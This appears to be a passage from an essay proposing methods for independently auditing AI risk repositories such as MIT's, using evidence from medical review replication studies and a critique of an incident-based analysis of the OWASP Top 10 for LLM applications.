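*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports error rates of up to 50% in medical reviews. One study it covers compared having two people extract data independently with having one person extract it and a second check it. The second method produced about 22% more errors but took 49 minutes less on average. In another study, median error rates were 24% to 26% at every level of experience, so a small audit team could train students to do much of the extraction.

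Twelve documents would yield nearly 300 rows, but the rows would not be independent tests, because one extractor's habits affect every row from a document. The eating disorder review has this problem. Two people checked 1,075 pieces of data that software had extracted from 25 reviews and found 92.8% accurate. The 95% confidence interval, 91.1% to 94.2%, is so narrow because it treats each piece as a separate test.

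Auditors make mistakes too. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026), Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues repeated the main calculation of 10 medical reviews, at first without seeing the original results. Eight of their 10 results differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or its precision. After they compared their work with the originals and corrected their errors, five still differed by that much. They had also disagreed with the original reviewers in 13 cases about whether a study qualified. Four of these disagreements came from incomplete or wrong instructions by their own coordinator, and three from their own misreadings. An audit of the MIT repository should likewise publish its blind results first, then a second set after the MIT team has had a chance to respond.

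To check the labels, two outsiders would code the traced entries using only MIT's published definitions. Slattery and colleagues recommend this kind of reliability study. Each coder would also record a second choice, to separate near misses from real confusion. They would label a subset twice, first from the entry alone and then with the source document open, to measure how much a user loses by having only the database. If the coders agreed on about 75% of some 350 entries, that rate would be accurate to about four percentage points. This is precise enough for the whole taxonomy, but the estimate for a single subdomain with 15 entries in the sample would be too imprecise.

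### Looking for missing and duplicate entries

Rerunning the original search is a poor way to test recall. Hamilton and colleagues had two specialists rerun 43 published searches for which the original number of results was known. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches, and the other's in 21. These discrepancies probably arose partly from undisclosed settings and differences between search platforms, so they are weak evidence about whether important studies were missing.

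A list of relevant documents is a better test if people unconnected with the repository write it before looking at the repository's contents. Two auditors then apply MIT's selection rules to the list and check whether the repository includes the documents that pass. If it included 32 of 40 eligible documents, recall would be 80%, with a plausible range of 65% to 90%.

The auditors would also need to know whether the MIT team rejected a missing document or never found it. Even careful teams disagree about which documents to include. In *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021) repeated the selection of studies for a review of omega-3 fatty acids in kidney patients, using a random 25% of the search results. They accepted 17 studies, of which the original review had included 13, and rejected four others that it had included.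 They couldn't explain the differences, although both teams were looking for randomised trials, a much better defined category than "AI risk framework".

To make the test harder, the list of incidents should come from sources that the database rarely uses, such as court files, regulators' collision reports and local newspapers. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database's most common sources in May 2024 were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. They also submitted one incident each to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC to learn how submission worked. Auditors could submit 20 real incidents that meet the published criteria and record how many the editors accept and how long they take.

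Checking for duplicates requires software, because 1,725 entries form almost 1.5 million pairs. The program should compare entries both within and across subdomains, using a loose similarity threshold to suggest possible duplicates. Two people should then mark each suggested pair as the same risk, a broader and a narrower version of one risk, or different risks. To estimate how many duplicates the program misses, someone could reword 50 existing entries, add them to a copy of the database and count how many the program matches to the originals. Reworded entries are probably easier to match than real duplicates by different authors, so the program would probably find a smaller share of the real ones.

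### Recalculating the results

Auditors can measure the overlap between documents with the corrected covered area, the formula applied earlier to DeepMind's taxonomies. They would then recalculate the main percentages. Suppose a repository draws on four documents, and B is a revised version of A:

| Document | Entries | Entries on malicious use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 40% |
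| C | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 3 | 30% |

Malicious use makes up 19% of all entries, because C's long list dominates the total. The share is 30% if each document has equal weight, and 27% if A and B share one document's weight. A finding that holds under all three methods is the safest to quote.

Deciding which documents belong to a lineage takes judgement. A strict rule would group only revisions by the same authors, while a looser one would include any document that adopts another's categories. The simplest solution is to calculate the results under both rules and publish the groupings.

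The easiest check uses the change log. MIT dates and logs each update, so auditors can compare two saved versions and check whether the log accounts for every row added, removed or relabeled. This might resolve arithmetic errors such as the 22 entries not counted in any published category. For incident databases, the most important changes to look for are merged records and labels that a new model has reassigned.

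### What happened when OWASP's list met 6,639 incidents

Several of these steps have been tried on a related list, the Top 10 security risks for applications built on large language models, which is published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 public records. Both authors help lead the project that produces the list, so this was not an independent audit.

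Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every record to one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. One author then reviewed 1,200 records, labelling each before seeing the models' votes. Lambros and Wilson used human checks to estimate the models' precision and recall in each category, corrected the counts and ranked the categories.

Precision, the share of records with a given label that belonged under it, ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions, to 13% for weaknesses in how applications store and search text as numbers. Simply counting labels would therefore have been badly misleading about the second category.

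The corrected ranking barely agreed with the experts' ranking. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from worse than chance to moderate. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked 12th by incidents. Misinformation ranked second by incidents and 13th in the experts' vote.

This is partly because 6,297 of the 6,639 records (95%) came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 came from AIAAIC. A vulnerability record describes a flaw in a program, which the developer may have fixed before anyone exploited it. Many of these "incidents" would be hazards at most under the OECD's definition. The ranking therefore mostly measures which software flaws people find and report, and is weak evidence about which risks harm people most often.

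The AIAAIC records may still have had a large influence on the ranking. Nobody measured the models' precision on them, so the statistical model started from an assumed 50%. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also assumed that the labels captured only about 1% of the true cases. Under the simplest correction, which multiplies the count by precision and divides by recall, one AIAAIC record in those categories would count as about 50 incidents, while a security record with 90% precision and 80% recall would count as about one. The actual model is more complicated, but Lambros and Wilson warn that misinformation's high rank depends on this unmeasured part of the data. Checking all 342 records by hand would have taken one person about a week.

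Subtraction also casts doubt on how Lambros and Wilson explain two of their counts. They attribute the 863 records labelled as weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation, which are typical AIAAIC subjects, but at least 521 of those records must be security records. They describe the 2,394 out-of-scope records as harms such as biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition, but at least 2,052 of those must also be security records. Elsewhere they state that the classifier behind the ranking never uses the out-of-scope label, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,394 out-of-scope records.

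The test also shows why blind labelling matters. The reviewer's blind label differed from the models' consensus for 75% of records, but the final label differed for only 46%. If both figures cover all 1,200 records, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases after seeing it. The reviewer may have been correcting real mistakes or deferring to the models. A second reviewer who never saw the models' votes could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

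Lambros and Wilson found that four "frontier" classifiers did not change the order, which supports the claim that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on which of these models does the labelling. They conclude from this that the expert ranking is robust, but a classifier has no effect on how people voted. The test is also narrow because three of the four were the same models, by name, that had labelled the records, and all four date from 2024 or 2025.

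OWASP's 2026 list, published in August, gives the incident ranking a quarter of the weight and the vote three-quarters. The poor quality of the incident data justified giving it less weight.

### Who could do it, and what publishers would need to release

The MIT audit would take about 350 hours, or three weeks for three people. This assumes six minutes to trace an entry, six hours for each person to extract the risks from a document, and three minutes for each label. Re-extraction would take the longest, at 144 hours. A team with less money could re-extract only half the documents and keep the recall and labelling tests, which address the bigger unknowns.

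A university group that has not written any of the source frameworks would be a good auditor. Companies that sell competing taxonomies or audits would have a conflict of interest. So would the experts who suggested documents to MIT, since they would be judging their own advice. Several groups could also divide the work, as Pieper and colleagues suggest for medical reviews, with each taking its own random sample.

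Money for an audit is harder to find. Hamilton and colleagues list lack of funding, conflicts of interest and difficulty publishing results among the obstacles to replication in medicine. Repository funders could reserve a small part of each grant for an outside check. Coefficient Giving could pay for an audit of the MIT repository without compromising the audit, as long as the auditors published their plan first and were free to publish whatever they found. Pieper and colleagues describe a format from psychology that would help, in which a journal commits to publishing a replication before anyone knows the result, and the original authors comment on the plan.

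Publishers would need to release:

- a fixed copy of each version, with permanent entry numbers, sources and page numbers
- every document or incident they rejected, with the reason
- the coding instructions, and the model and prompts if software assigned the labels
- a record of merged, deleted and relabelled entries.

MIT already publishes its data and the page numbers. The AI Incident Database offered weekly copies of its data in 2024, while AIAAIC reserved its harm data for paying members. Lambros and Wilson were unusually open about the labels in the OWASP test, releasing the reviewer's blind label, the models' consensus and the final label for all 1,200 records. But they replaced the source databases' identifiers with their own, so outsiders can't easily match a label to the original advisory.

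### Would the effort be better spent on measuring harm?

A repository could pass all eight steps and still list risks that are imaginary or extremely unlikely. Whiting and colleagues similarly note that a medical review can have a low risk of bias even if every study it includes is poor, as long as the reviewers take the poor quality into account.

A serious objection is that if the entries can't show how much harm AI causes, a funder might do better to pay for hospital studies, accident records or surveys of fraud victims. Experience in medicine seems to support this view. After Hamilton and colleagues corrected their own errors, none of the 10 results changed in direction or statistical significance. Mathes and colleagues describe a study in which half the reviews contained errors but no conclusion changed.

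That reassurance applies only partly to repositories. A medical review usually combines many studies into one estimate, so a single error has little effect. People often use a repository to look up individual entries or count those in a small category, where a few errors can change the answer. Research on harm also needs shared categories and a way to recognise duplicates, or its results will be hard to combine.

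The objection holds for large or frequent audits. Checking every entry each year would cost far more than it was worth, especially for a database that people mainly use as a checklist. But researchers already use MIT's labels to compare laws, company filings and incidents, and the missing reliability study would be cheap, since two coders could test 350 entries in about a week. It could be done before anyone spends years collecting data on harm under the same 24 headings.
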